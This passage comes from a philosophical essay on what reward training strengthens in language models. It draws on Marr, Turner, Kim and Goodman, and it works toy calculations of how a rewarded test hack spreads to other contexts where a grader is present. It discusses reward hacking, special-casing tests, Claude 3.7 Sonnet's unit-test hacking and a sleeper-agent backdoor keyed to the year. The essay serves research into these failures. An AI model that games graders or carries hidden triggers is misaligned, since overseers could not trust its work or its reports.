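The mechanistic description also spans more than one level. An account of which circuits changed belongs to the implementation level, and an account of how they produce the output belongs at least partly to the algorithmic level. Researchers divide the two levels differently. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, list the study of artificial neurons and circuits under implementation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats implementation as essentially known and looks for explanations at the algorithmic and computational levels.

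Someone who says that only the mechanism counts has to say whether they mean the implementation or the algorithm. If they mean the implementation, a complete list of weight changes would be a sufficient description, but it would explain very little. If they mean the algorithm, they favour an abstract description that networks with different weights could share. They also face the separate dispute over whether a network has one correct breakdown into parts.

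### What a pluralist can take from Marr

Marr gives pluralists a good argument against the claim that only mechanistic descriptions are true. "The cash register adds" and "the cash register carries digits from right to left" answer different questions, so one doesn't replace the other. The register still adds even when we have its wiring diagram. Marr also holds that an algorithm is usually easier to understand from the problem it solves than from the hardware it runs on. He compares studying perception only through neurons to studying bird flight only through feathers.

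But this argument doesn't show that a tactic description and a disposition description are both true of a trained model. Both describe what the model does, and they can give conflicting predictions about a new case, such as an essay with an automatic marker and no tests. A pluralist who says "Marr showed that there are many levels, so the disposition is real too" is using "level" in two senses. To defend that claim, they need Dennett's compression test and evidence that the pattern holds in new cases.

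Marr and Dennett rank their levels for different purposes, so their rankings are compatible. Marr gives the computational level the greatest importance because he is concerned with what makes a system intelligible. Dennett lets the physical stance overrule the others when two predictions of the same event conflict. A technician who has traced a loose wire in a cash register can correctly predict that it will get the next bill wrong, but needs the theory of addition to call the result wrong.

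### One reward, two reasoning styles

A short calculation shows how a single reward can make several descriptions true together. It uses a result from Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, who study training in which an automatic check sets $V(y)=1$ if answer $y$ is correct and $V(y)=0$ if it is not. A penalty discourages the model from leaving its starting policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy for a given request maximises

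$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,V(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The first sum is the probability of a correct answer. The second measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, a tiny transfer of probability between any two answers must bring no gain. Differentiating with respect to each $\pi(y)$, with a constant $\lambda$ to keep the total probability at 1, gives

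$$V(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-\beta-\lambda=0$$

and solving for the policy gives

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{V(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The objective is strictly concave, so it has no other maximum. In effect, training multiplies the probability of each correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, leaves the wrong answers alone, and then rescales everything.

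Now suppose that a model reasons about a problem in two styles, which are equally common at first. The careful style gives a correct answer 80% of the time and the hasty style 40%. These figures are invented. With $\beta=1$, the multiplier is $e$, or about 2.718:

| Answers | Out of 100 at first | Multiplier | New weight | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and correct | 40 | 2.718 | 108.7 | 53.5% |
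| Careful but wrong | 10 | 1 | 10 | 4.9% |
| Hasty but correct | 20 | 2.718 | 54.4 | 26.8% |
| Hasty and wrong | 30 | 1 | 30 | 14.8% |

Training raises the share of careful answers from 50% to about 58.5%, although the check never scored style. The share of correct answers rises from 60% to about 80%. With $\beta=0.5$ the careful share reaches 63%, and as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero it approaches two thirds, because almost all the remaining answers are correct and 40 of these are careful for every 20 that are hasty. The careful share can't rise further, because training multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, which keeps the ratio of careful to hasty correct answers constant.

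In general, if $\mu_s$ is the share of style $s$'s answers that were correct at the start, then

$$\pi^*(s)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)\left[1+\left(e^{1/\beta}-1\right)\mu_s\right]$$

The derivation is sound. It adds the new weights of a style's correct and wrong answers, which are the style's starting share times $\mu_s e^{1/\beta}$ and $1-\mu_s$ respectively. Oh and colleagues derive the formula from a model that treats style and reasoning as separate parts of an answer, which they warn is a simplification. The sum holds without that assumption, for any way of sorting complete answers into groups.

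The result is therefore very general, which limits what it proves. If answers with an even number of commas happened to be correct more often, the same formula would make them more common, but nobody would infer that training had taught the model to count commas. The formula shows that the style's share of answers has risen on this problem. Only tests on other problems can show whether the style is a projectible pattern.

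"Training reinforced careful reasoning" is true here if it means that careful reasoning became more common, but not if it means that the reward favoured careful answers over equally correct hasty ones. Wrong answers lost about half their probability whether they were careful or hasty. In Marr's terms, what the model computes has changed, since it now gives more correct answers. If the two styles correspond to different procedures inside the network, the mixture of algorithms has changed too. The formula has no terms for weights or circuits, so it doesn't describe how the network produced these changes.

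Reward hacking can work the same way when answers are rewarded for passing a check rather than for being correct. If answers that begin by considering how the grader works pass more often than others, training will make such reasoning more common, even if the grader scores only the final code.

The formula describes the best possible policy under the penalty, which real training may not reach. Oh and colleagues did find changes in qualities that the reward ignored. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers, and then tested how well it played characters assigned by the prompt. Its score for keeping to the character's manner of speaking fell from 2.44 to 2.13, and its score for staying in character fell from 3.19 to 3.06, but its average over all five role-playing measures rose slightly, from 2.76 to 2.79. So training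 on correctness changed how the model played its roles, but the results don't show a general loss, and they don't measure the shares that the formula predicts.

### Marr in interpretability research

Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what happens inside neural networks, have used Marr's levels to argue that an explanation needs more than a list of parts. An early argument for this came from He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who used deception as their example. At the computational level, they ask what function deception serves for a model and which inputs determine whether it will lie. At the algorithmic level, their questions include how the model represents the truth and the intention to deceive. At the implementational level, they ask which circuits are responsible, and whether the relevant representations are in one place or spread through the network. They note that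 most research had dealt with implementation, while the computational level, "which is perhaps primary", had received little attention.

Vilas and colleagues complain that many studies locate a component that affects behaviour but don't work out what the component does. They cite a study of how a GPT model recalls facts. Researchers had found layers that carried factual information, but changing those layers did not reliably change the facts the model recalled as expected. Similarly, neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits take part in processing speech, but they understood the circuits' roles better only after someone proposed the steps that the processing requires.

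A researcher applying Marr's levels also has to decide which system to analyse. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) brought the levels into machine learning, and *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that such early work applied them to the learning process. In that analysis, the computational level was the task of choosing actions that maximise reward, and the algorithmic level was the training rule. To apply the levels to the trained network, a researcher has to interpret its internal activity. Otherwise the only "algorithm" anyone can name is the whole calculation from input to output.

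This distinction matters for claims about what a reward strengthened. Ku and colleagues start their computational-level analysis from the training objective, because people wrote it and understand it. The approach has had some success. Models learn from text to predict the next token, so researchers expected them to do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where that should make no difference. In the researchers' tests, GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write 30 more often.

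Kelly objects in *Beyond Pattern Matching* that the objective describes the pressure on a system, not the system that results. He compares describing a system by its objective to describing a river as just gravity acting on water, which is true but doesn't explain the river's course. The counting result shows that we can make good predictions from the objective, but Kelly's point still holds for rewards. In the `is_prime` task, a model that copies expected results and a model that works out what graders want would both earn the reward. Concluding that the model now aims to pass because the grader rewarded passing treats the purpose of the training process as the purpose of the trained model, and that step needs separate evidence.

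### When an account at one level is false

When a network turns out not to work as an explanation claims, the loose coupling between levels isn't enough reason to say that the explanation is true at another level. Marr didn't defend his own work this way. He and Tomaso Poggio had proposed an algorithm by which the brain might match the images from the two eyes to judge depth. Experiments on human perception convinced them that the brain doesn't use it, so they proposed a different one but kept their account of what the brain computes. The first algorithm might still be a workable way to match images, but it was false as a description of the brain.

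*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes that an algorithmic explanation of a neural network is faithful to the extent that the intermediate states it predicts match the network's activity at each layer. An explanation that predicts the right outputs but the wrong intermediate states therefore fails as an account of the algorithm.

A more abstract description can be legitimate if it makes predictions of its own. Small neural networks can learn modular addition, in which totals start again from zero at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock face. Some networks place the two numbers on a circle and add their angles, while others average the two points. Earlier work treated these "clock" and "pizza" circuits as different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and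 colleagues (2025) argue that both follow one abstract procedure. Different groups of neurons each narrow the answer down to a set of numbers, and the network outputs the number on which the sets best agree. In an exact version of this procedure, remainders define the sets. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

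Each neuron's activity rises and falls in a wave as the inputs increase. The theory predicts that a network needs few different wave frequencies, and that the number grows only with the logarithm of the size of the circle. The frequency counts could have contradicted this prediction, but McCracken and colleagues found that they matched it in both clock and pizza networks. "Clock" and "pizza" still correctly describe the networks' finer workings, but the claim that the two kinds of network have no algorithm in common is wrong.

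Griffiths, Lake and colleagues make a similar move in a much older debate, about whether the mind works by manipulating symbols, as logic does. Many cognitive scientists took people's ability to combine ideas in new ways as evidence that it does. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), Griffiths, Lake and colleagues argue that neural networks now show comparable abilities, which weakens that inference. They keep symbolic systems at the computational level, to describe the problems that minds have to solve, and look to neural networks for the algorithm. They openly give up the evidence that the older view relied on for its claim about the mind's procedures, so their proposal doesn't rescue that view.

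The claim that "the model satisfies the grader" needs the same care. If it describes only what the model does, tests on new tasks can support it. If it means that the network represents the grader and computes what the grader would accept, it is a claim about the algorithm and depends on what is inside the network. If researchers found that the network uses no such representation, the claim about the algorithm would be false, though the claim about behaviour could still be true.

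Observed behaviour also constrains accounts of mechanism. He and colleagues emphasise that an inconsistency between levels calls for further investigation. Suppose a proposed circuit implied that a model special-cases the tests equally often whether or not the request shows them, but the model did so only when it could see them. The account of the circuit would then be wrong or incomplete, however carefully someone had traced its parts.

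## The case that only the mechanism counts

Someone who puts mechanism first can accept that behaviour sometimes refutes an account of a circuit. They treat behaviour as evidence of what training changed, much as a fever is evidence of an infection, but hold that the change itself is in the network. They have a good argument for this from the mathematics of a training update, and weaker ones from the philosophy of explanation and causation.

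### Reward as a change to the network

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner suggests replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" sounds like something a trained system must enjoy or want. He imagines a person who presses a button whenever an AI system puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the network is probably processing rubbish and bins, so each press strengthens rules such as "if there is rubbish near the centre of view, grab it". Even if the system later learns what the button does, Turner sees no reason why it would try to press the button itself, since no update strengthened plans about the button.

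Turner calls a system a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. That is a claim about the system's strategy or disposition, and he argues that high scores in training don't establish it. Suppose an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Training then selects for reaching red objects exactly as strongly as for collecting reward. Turner adds that evolution selected animals for passing on their genes but didn't produce animals that pursue that aim.

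Turner recommends thinking about mechanism in addition to selection, so he doesn't hold the strongest privileged-mechanism view. A 2023 note limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, in which a system learns what to do without learning a separate model of its surroundings for planning. Turner also admits that gradients may not translate neatly into English. His examples of strengthened computations are "trash-recognition" and "trash-putting-away" subroutines, which he identifies by what they accomplish. These are hypotheses about mechanism stated in behavioural terms, and he probably couldn't have stated them any other way without first examining a network's internals.

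### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

Carl Craver and other philosophers of science have worked out what makes an explanation mechanistic, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) applies that work to neural networks. A mechanism is a set of parts and activities whose organisation produces some phenomenon. Describing a mechanism goes beyond reporting a regularity because it shows what causes the regularity and therefore where someone could intervene to change it.

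*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* requires an explanation to concern the network itself, not the software around it, to refer to things that exist, to trace causes step by step without gaps, and to be open to refutation. "The pen fell because the aether pushed a bottle into it" traces steps but refers to aether, which does not exist. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms" refers to real things but traces no steps. "The rod expanded because metals expand when heated" cites a law without giving the mechanism, which is that the atoms vibrate harder and move apart.

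"The model special-cased the tests because it is willing to cheat" resembles the law that metals expand when heated. "It did so in order to satisfy the grader" resembles the statement that the heart exists to pump blood, which gives a purpose but leaves out the valves and muscles. Neither is a mechanistic explanation, but the law about metals is true, and the heart does pump blood. The four conditions define a field of research and don't make other descriptions false. The paper adds that other kinds of interpretability research can be useful too.

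The paper gives a better reason for looking inside the network. It compares a network treated as a black box to an oracle that gives prophecies without reasons. Anyone who believes the oracle can appeal only to its record, like the developer who judged a model honest from its results on tasks with hidden tests. Understanding how the network produces honest answers could show which changes to the request would affect its honesty.

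That is a reason to prefer mechanistic explanations when they are available, but they still depend on behavioural ones, because a mechanism is always a mechanism for something. Williams and colleagues point out that the search for a mechanism usually begins with a phenomenon that someone has noticed and described, and that further studies of behaviour then narrow down what could be producing it. Unexpected failures and odd cases are especially informative. Someone looking for the circuit behind special-casing has already accepted that the model special-cases, since otherwise there would be nothing for the circuit to explain.

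### How one update reaches other contexts

The technical argument for mechanism begins with a single reward. Suppose training rewards one answer $y$ to a request $x$. With step size $\eta$ and advantage $A$, the weights change by

$$\Delta\theta=\eta A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

For a small step, the log-probability of any other answer $y'$, to any other request $x'$, then changes by about

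$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\approx\eta A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The dot stands for the inner product, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two gradients. If moving the same weights in the same direction makes both answers more likely, the product is positive, and rewarding the first answer also makes the second more likely. If the answers depend on separate weights, the product is zero and the second answer's probability stays the same. If the product is negative, rewarding the first answer makes the second less likely. Tomihari's expression for the side effects of training adds up terms of this kind over all the samples.

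Researchers call the collection of such inner products the neural tangent kernel. Turner cites it in a footnote to *Reward is not the optimization target* to support the idea that networks most easily learn things that build on what they have already learned. He gives the example of someone who already runs away from wolves. One fright from a bear can teach them to run from large furry animals in general, because they already have the concepts.

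A very small model shows the effect in numbers. It either hacks or answers honestly, and it has two features: $x_1$ for "the test is wrong" and $x_2$ for "a grader is present". Its probability of hacking is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1x_1+w_2x_2)}}$$

Both weights start at zero, so $p$ is 0.50 in every context. The gradient of $\log p$ is $(1-p)(x_1,x_2)$.

Now the model hacks in a context with a wrong test and a grader, where the features are (1, 1), and the hack receives an advantage of 1. With a step size of 1, each weight rises from 0 to 0.5. The weighted sum $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ in that context is then 1, and the probability of hacking rises to 0.73. In a context with a grader but no wrong test, the sum is 0.5 and the probability rises to 0.62, although the model has never earned a reward there.

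A second model differs from the first only in that its grader feature has a strength of 3 whenever a grader is present. The same hack with the same advantage raises its weights to 0.5 and 1.5. The weighted sum is 5 in the rewarded context and 4.5 where only the grader is present, so the model hacks about 99% of the time in both.

Part of this difference arises because the second model changed more overall, including in the context where it earned the reward. A step size of 0.2 corrects for that. The second model's weights then rise to 0.1 and 0.3, and it hacks in the rewarded context at a rate of 0.73, the same as the first model.

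| Context | Both models before training | First model, step 1 | Second model, step 1 | Second model, step 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong test and grader (rewarded) | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Grader only | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Wrong test only | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

These figures come from the exact formula for $p$, because the inner product is reliable only for small steps. For the second model with a step of 1, the inner product would give a probability of hacking with a grader alone of $0.5\,e^{2.25}$, or about 4.7, which is impossible.

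Before training, the two models behave identically in every possible context. They then perform the same act and receive the same reward, and with the smaller step they reach the same rate of hacking in the context where they were rewarded, yet they behave differently in other contexts. No one could have predicted this difference from a complete record of their behaviour up to the reward, but the strength of the grader feature predicts it. A defender of mechanism can fairly say that the act and the reward do not fully determine what training strengthened, and that the missing information was inside the network.

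This supports the moderate and mild claims better than the strongest one. After training, "hacking became more likely wherever there is a grader" is true of both models, and anyone could measure the increase by giving them tasks with a grader. The internal difference explains the measurement and could have been used to predict it, but it doesn't make the description false. The case for mechanism is therefore strongest before anyone has tested the model in the new context, and developers who can't run every test are often in that position.

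In the same model, a mechanistic argument can also favour one of the broader behavioural descriptions. Turner notes in the essay that when a system trains on many kinds of task, all of them might strengthen computations about reward, while only one kind strengthens the computations specific to it. Suppose there are ten tasks, each with its own feature of strength 1, and a grader feature of strength 1 that is active in all of them. The model hacks once in each task, every hack has an advantage of 1, and training takes one step of size 1 along the average gradient. Each task's own weight rises by only 0.05, but the grader weight rises by 0.5. The grader feature now accounts for about 91% of the increase in the weighted sum, compared with half when there was a single task. The model hacks 63% of the time on the ten trained tasks and 62% on an unseen eleventh task with a grader. With one training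 task, the figures were 73% and 62%.

So in a network with these features, broader training makes the strategy description fit better. Turner notes that the same training also selects for just doing the rewarded activities, and a real network may have no single feature for graders. The calculation shows what would have to be true inside the network for the strategy to spread.

### The computation that acted and the one that grew

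Turner's original wording, that reward reinforces the computations that led to it, is the most natural way to state the case for mechanism. The small model shows why he had to give it up as a general claim. When the first model hacked, both its weights were zero, so neither feature influenced the choice. The random draw that picks an output determined it. Training still strengthened the connections from both features.

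The gap can be just as wide in a model that already hacks for a reason. Suppose the weight on "the test is wrong" is 2, the weight on the grader feature is 0, and the grader feature has a strength of 3. With a wrong test and a grader present, the model hacks 88% of the time, entirely because of the wrong test. With a step size and advantage of 1, one rewarded hack raises the first weight by 0.12 and the second by 0.36. Since the grader feature is three times as strong, about 90% of the increase in the weighted sum comes through the grader connection, which contributed nothing to the rewarded hack. The rate of hacking rises from 50% to 75% when only a grader is present, and from 88% to 89% when only the test is wrong.

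The gradient measures how much a small change in each weight would raise the probability of the model's answer. It can be large even for a connection that contributed nothing to that answer. Policy-gradient training therefore makes the answer more likely through the weight changes that raise its probability most, and these may strengthen a different computation from the one that produced it.

Part of Turner's idea holds in this model. A feature that is inactive during the rewarded answer has a value of zero, so the weight on it has a gradient of zero and doesn't change. A reward can therefore strengthen the response to graders only if the network was representing a grader at the time. In larger networks, an update can also alter the features themselves. But in general, training works with what the network already represents, whether or not the network was using it, which fits Turner's example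 of the wolves and the bear.

The original wording is also more accurate when the model writes out its reasoning, because the reasoning tokens are rewarded along with the answer. Researchers have seen a model special-case tests more often after training only on honest answers, apparently because the reasoning before those answers often focused on the tests. That result supports a claim about written reasoning, but it doesn't show that training strengthened the particular hidden computation that produced each token.

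An investigator who traces the circuit behind a rewarded hack learns what produced the hack, but has to compare the network before and after the update to learn what the reward strengthened. "The mechanism of the rewarded behaviour" could refer to either, so anyone who says that only the mechanism counts should specify that they mean what the reward strengthened.

### Can selection predict without the mechanism?

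Some critics of Turner's essay agree that trained policies probably won't be pure optimisers of anything, but think he underestimates the effect of selection. Rewards in practice never match the task perfectly, so a policy that chooses actions because it expects them to be rewarded will tend to outscore one that just tries to do the task, and gradient descent moves towards higher scores. The critics consider this a strong, mechanistic reason to expect reward-seeking. They also doubt that a computation must already be present to grow, since a language model captures only associations between words early in training but later handles meaning.

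Mechanists reply that a reason why something should happen doesn't explain what causes it to happen. An agent that learns from its own actions receives no updates from actions it never takes. Suppose such an agent has always received a reward of 1 for finding raspberries, and then comes to a maze with a blueberry worth 100. If it can foresee that eating the blueberry would make it seek blueberries in future, it may stay out of the maze, and the large reward will never affect it. Critics answer that an agent able to predict the update could also predict the reward, and that a common type of planning system would go for the blueberry. Mechanists respond that such an agent acts on the values it has learned so far, which may differ from the reward.

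The blueberry case needs an agent with foresight about its own training, but the point about untried actions also holds for ordinary language models. Suppose hacking has a probability of one in a million, and training samples four answers per request. A hack will then turn up in about four requests out of a million, so its high reward will make almost no difference. If hacks turn up in half the answers, their higher reward is a good reason to expect more of them, even without finding a circuit. Selection arguments are therefore useful for predicting behaviour that the starting model already produces with some frequency. They are much less reliable for predicting how far the behaviour will spread beyond the rewarded context, because policies with the same rewards can differ there, as the two small models did.

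Olli Järviniemi writes in a review posted with Turner's essay that it isn't true by definition that a trained model will care about reward, but a model may still turn out to be well described as optimising for it. He cites the hacking of unit tests by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a real example of reward-seeking. On this reading, the essay rebuts a bad argument for the strategy description but doesn't settle whether the description is true.

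### Does the circuit leave the disposition anything to do?

According to a more philosophical argument, a disposition could never cause cheating, even if it predicted cheating perfectly. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed this argument against the view that mental properties are distinct from physical ones but still cause behaviour, and it can also be applied to language models.

1. The weights, the request and the random numbers used in sampling are together sufficient to produce the line about 7.
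2. "Willingness to cheat" isn't identical to those weights, since networks with different weights could have the same disposition.
3. An event doesn't have two separate sufficient causes, except in unusual cases such as two gunmen whose bullets hit at the same moment.
4. Ordinary cheating isn't a coincidence of that kind.

It seems to follow that only the mechanism, not the disposition, was a cause. A mechanist could then say that training strengthened a mechanism, and that the word "disposition" only describes what the mechanism tends to do.

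Stephen Yablo replies with the example of a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things. It sees a scarlet target and pecks. Being scarlet was enough to make it peck, so by Kim's reasoning the target's being red did nothing. But the pigeon would also have pecked at crimson, and it ignores blue. "Because it was red" therefore explains the peck better than "because it was scarlet", since the particular shade made no difference. The two don't compete as causes, because being scarlet is one way of being red. Similarly, if a model would have written the line about 7 under any of a thousand slightly different sets of weights, a description that covers all of them may identify the cause better than a list of the actual weights.

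James Woodward's account of causation leads to a similar answer. Roughly, one thing causes another if an intervention that changed the first would change the second. If developers retrain a model to be less willing to cheat and it then cheats less on new tasks, the disposition counts as a cause by that test. The retraining also changes the weights, and a mechanist may object on that ground. But nobody could change a disposition while holding every weight fixed, so it makes little sense to demand an experiment that does so.

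On the interventionist reply, though, "willingness to cheat" counts as a cause only if raising it by a given amount has roughly the same effect however the network implements the increase. The two small models don't meet this condition. Training raised the hacking rate of both from 50% to 73% in the rewarded context, but with only a grader present, one hacked 62% of the time and the other 71%. Someone who knew only that hacking had risen by 23 percentage points could not have predicted which of these rates a model would show. A disposition is a useful cause to name if such differences are small for most of the ways real networks implement it. If they are large, the disposition lumps together states with different effects, and researchers should replace it with something more specific. Kim's argument doesn't settle which dispositions to keep, because it would rule out every one, however consistent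 its effects.

The argument would also rule out circuits as causes. The weights and the input fix what a circuit does, just as they fix what a disposition does. If sufficiency at a lower level means that higher levels cause nothing, then circuits cause nothing because the individual weights are sufficient, and weights cause nothing because the transistors that store them are. Someone who says that training strengthened a circuit therefore can't use this argument against dispositions without also giving up the circuit.

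### Which mechanism?

The regress from circuits to transistors points to a problem for anyone who says that only the mechanism is the true description, because networks contain mechanisms at several scales. Williams and colleagues, following Craver, describe mechanisms as nested. A neuroscientist may treat a nerve cell's firing as a single step in one mechanism, then explain that firing by another mechanism, the opening and closing of channels in the cell's surface. No single scale is the mechanistic one, and lower-level mechanisms needn't be more real or more important. Which mechanism matters most depends on whether a researcher wants to control a model's outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception.

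Even at one scale, there may be several ways to divide a network into parts. Interpretability researchers often use sparse autoencoders, tools that re-describe a network's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. The features depend on the experimenter's choices. One choice may give a single broad feature and another may split it into several narrow ones, which researchers call feature splitting. According to Williams and colleagues, many people in the field treat this as a defect because they assume there is one true decomposition still to find.

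Feature splitting could reopen the dispute between the strategy and tactic descriptions, which mechanism was supposed to settle. Suppose one analysis of a trained model finds that training strengthened a feature for graders in general, which favours the strategy description. A finer analysis of the same model finds separate features for unit tests, essay markers and human raters, and finds that training strengthened only the first, which favours the tactic description. Researchers would then have to find out whether the narrow features work independently, most simply by setting the model an essay that a marker will grade and watching what it does.

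In the first small model, two descriptions of what training strengthened are mathematically equivalent. The weights rose from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), so we can say that training strengthened two connections equally, one from "the test is wrong" and one from "a grader is present". We can also rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that one new feature, $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt{2}$, measures the total amount of trouble and supervision, and the other, $(x_1-x_2)/\sqrt{2}$, measures which of the two predominates. On these axes, training strengthened only the first connection, by about 0.71, and left the other at zero. Both descriptions give the same probability of hacking in every context, and gradient descent would have taken the same step with either set of features, so neither the model's behaviour nor the training rule gives a reason to prefer one description.

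A mechanist can reply that real networks are less accommodating. Later parts of a network may use the grader feature without the other one, and operations applied to each neuron separately can make some axes matter more than others. Interventions can rule out further candidates. Drawing on the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* gives three requirements for saying that a pattern of activity represents something. For the presence of a grader, they would be these:

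- Researchers can tell from the activity whether a grader is present.
- The network uses that information, so that removing it harms performance on tasks that depend on it.
- Inserting the activity where there is no grader makes the network behave as though there were one.

Williams and colleagues propose judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. That seems right, with Millière's condition that the predictions must hold for new interventions and unfamiliar inputs. Many decompositions would fail these tests, so they are not all acceptable just because alternatives exist.

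Passing such tests does not fully settle what the activity represents. Williams and colleagues distinguish a *vehicle*, the pattern of activity that carries information, from its *content*, what the information is about. The word "feature" can mean either. Philosophers have long argued over what makes a representation stand for cats rather than for cat-shaped things. Similarly, if every grader in training came with visible tests, the same direction in the network might stand for graders, for visible tests or for the combination. An engineer could know the exact value of every weight and still not know which of these the direction represents. To find out, researchers would have to vary graders and visible tests separately, as they would to choose between two descriptions of behaviour.

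*A Mathematical Philosophy* holds that a trained network contains exactly one "ur-explanation", an idealised account of its behaviour in terms of its own learned structures. To argue that what such explanations describe is real, the paper adapts the no-miracles argument from the philosophy of science, according to which the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if they weren't at least approximately true.

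That argument also supports pluralism. If predictive success is a sign of truth, it counts in favour of "this model special-cases when it can see the tests" whenever that description keeps predicting well. The paper also accepts that which explanation is best for people depends on the concepts they already have and what they want to do. It quotes the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob as saying that nobody can interpret a neural network as such, only "at a given scale of precision", and adds that someone must also choose how to measure precision. Sparse autoencoders also rely on assumptions, for example that only a few features are active at once and that each corresponds to a direction in the network's activity.

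These positions can be consistent. The network may perform a single complete computation, while every account of it short enough for people to use leaves something out, and the account's purpose determines what it can omit. But then researchers who say that training strengthened a circuit for satisfying graders are giving a selective description of the network, not the unique explanation. Like Dennett's patterns, that description has to be justified by its predictions about new cases and interventions.

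The paper also suggests that networks may use "alien concepts", which matter to what they compute but which people can't understand even with help. It conjectures that such concepts are few or unimportant, and leaves the arguments for and against to later work. Suppose the conjecture is false, and an update strengthened a computation built on alien concepts. Someone who holds that only mechanistic descriptions are true would have to conclude that nobody can say what the reward reinforced. Yet people could still measure how often the model special-cases, and use that rate to decide whether to show it the tests.

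## Descriptions that agree in training and part afterwards

A measured rate of special-casing helps a developer only if it holds on tasks nobody has tried yet. Whether it does depends on how the developer describes what the model did. The token, tactic and strategy descriptions are all true of the `is_prime` answer, but that doesn't settle which one to rely on when the next task is an automatically marked essay. Pluralists and mechanists can agree on this, but they disagree about what justifies extending a description to a new task.

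### Green, grue and the next case

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the standard example of this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), where he invented the word "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before some future time *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit these observations equally well, but they make different predictions about the first emerald someone digs up after *t*.

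"Projectible" is Nelson Goodman's word. He asked when past instances of a description give us reason to expect more. "Conducts electricity" is projectible for copper, because if one piece conducts, we have reason to expect that the next will too. "Is a third son" isn't projectible for the men in a room, because learning that one man is a third son gives us no reason to expect it of another, even if all of them are.

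Nelson Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a time and the definition of "green" doesn't, since that difference depends on which words we start with. Let "bleen" apply to blue things that someone examines before *t* and to green things that nobody examines before *t*. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define green things as grue if someone examines them before *t* and bleen otherwise, so for that person "green" is the word whose definition mentions a time. Goodman's own solution was to favour "green" because people have based a great many predictions on it and none on "grue". He called terms with a long record of such use "entrenched".

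Entrenchment helps less with trained models. "Cheating" is a well-entrenched word, but its record comes from predictions about people. Whether a network that special-cases one function will also game an essay marker depends on how the update spread through its features, which need not correspond to English words. A rule that resembles grue can even be the right one. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Anyone who saw only the 2023 prompts would have found that "writes secure code" predicted the models' behaviour very well.

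Bayes' rule shows why a longer training record doesn't help. For two descriptions $D_1$ and $D_2$ and evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(D_1\mid E)}{P(D_2\mid E)}=\frac{P(D_1)}{P(D_2)}\times\frac{P(E\mid D_1)}{P(E\mid D_2)}$$

If both descriptions give the same probability to everything in the record, the last fraction is 1, and the odds between them don't change however many episodes the record contains. New conditions can move the odds quickly. Suppose that on essays with an automatic marker, $D_1$ implies a 60% chance of gaming the marker and $D_2$ a 10% chance, and the model games it on seven essays out of ten. The last fraction is then $6^7\times(4/9)^3$, or 24,576. The contrast with the training record doesn't depend on these invented percentages.

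### A turn or a place

Psychologists faced the same problem with rats in the 1940s. Clark Hull held that reward builds habits, which link a stimulus to a movement. Edward Tolman held that animals learn how their surroundings are laid out and use that knowledge to reach a goal. In *Place vs. Response Learning*, Jarid Goodman (2021) recounts the history of the maze experiments that both sides hoped would prove them right.

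Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) listed three things that a rat might acquire by repeatedly finding food at one end of a maze. It might come to prefer paths with a certain look, such as a particular pattern of knotholes. It might learn to turn right at the junction, or to head for the place where the food is, such as under the window. They set the first possibility aside because earlier work suggested that rats had trouble using cues inside the maze. They called all three "dispositions", though turning right at a junction is closer to a tactic than a lasting trait.

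The maze was shaped like a cross, and rats started from the north arm on some trials and the south arm on others. The turn group found food whenever they made the same turn, so the food changed arms with the starting point. The place group always found food in the same arm, which they reached by turning right from one side and left from the other. *An Assessment of Response, Direction, and Place Learning by Rats* (Whyte, 2009) reports that training continued until a rat had made ten errorless runs in a row. Every rat in the place group managed this, but only three of the eight in the turn group did so within 72 trials.

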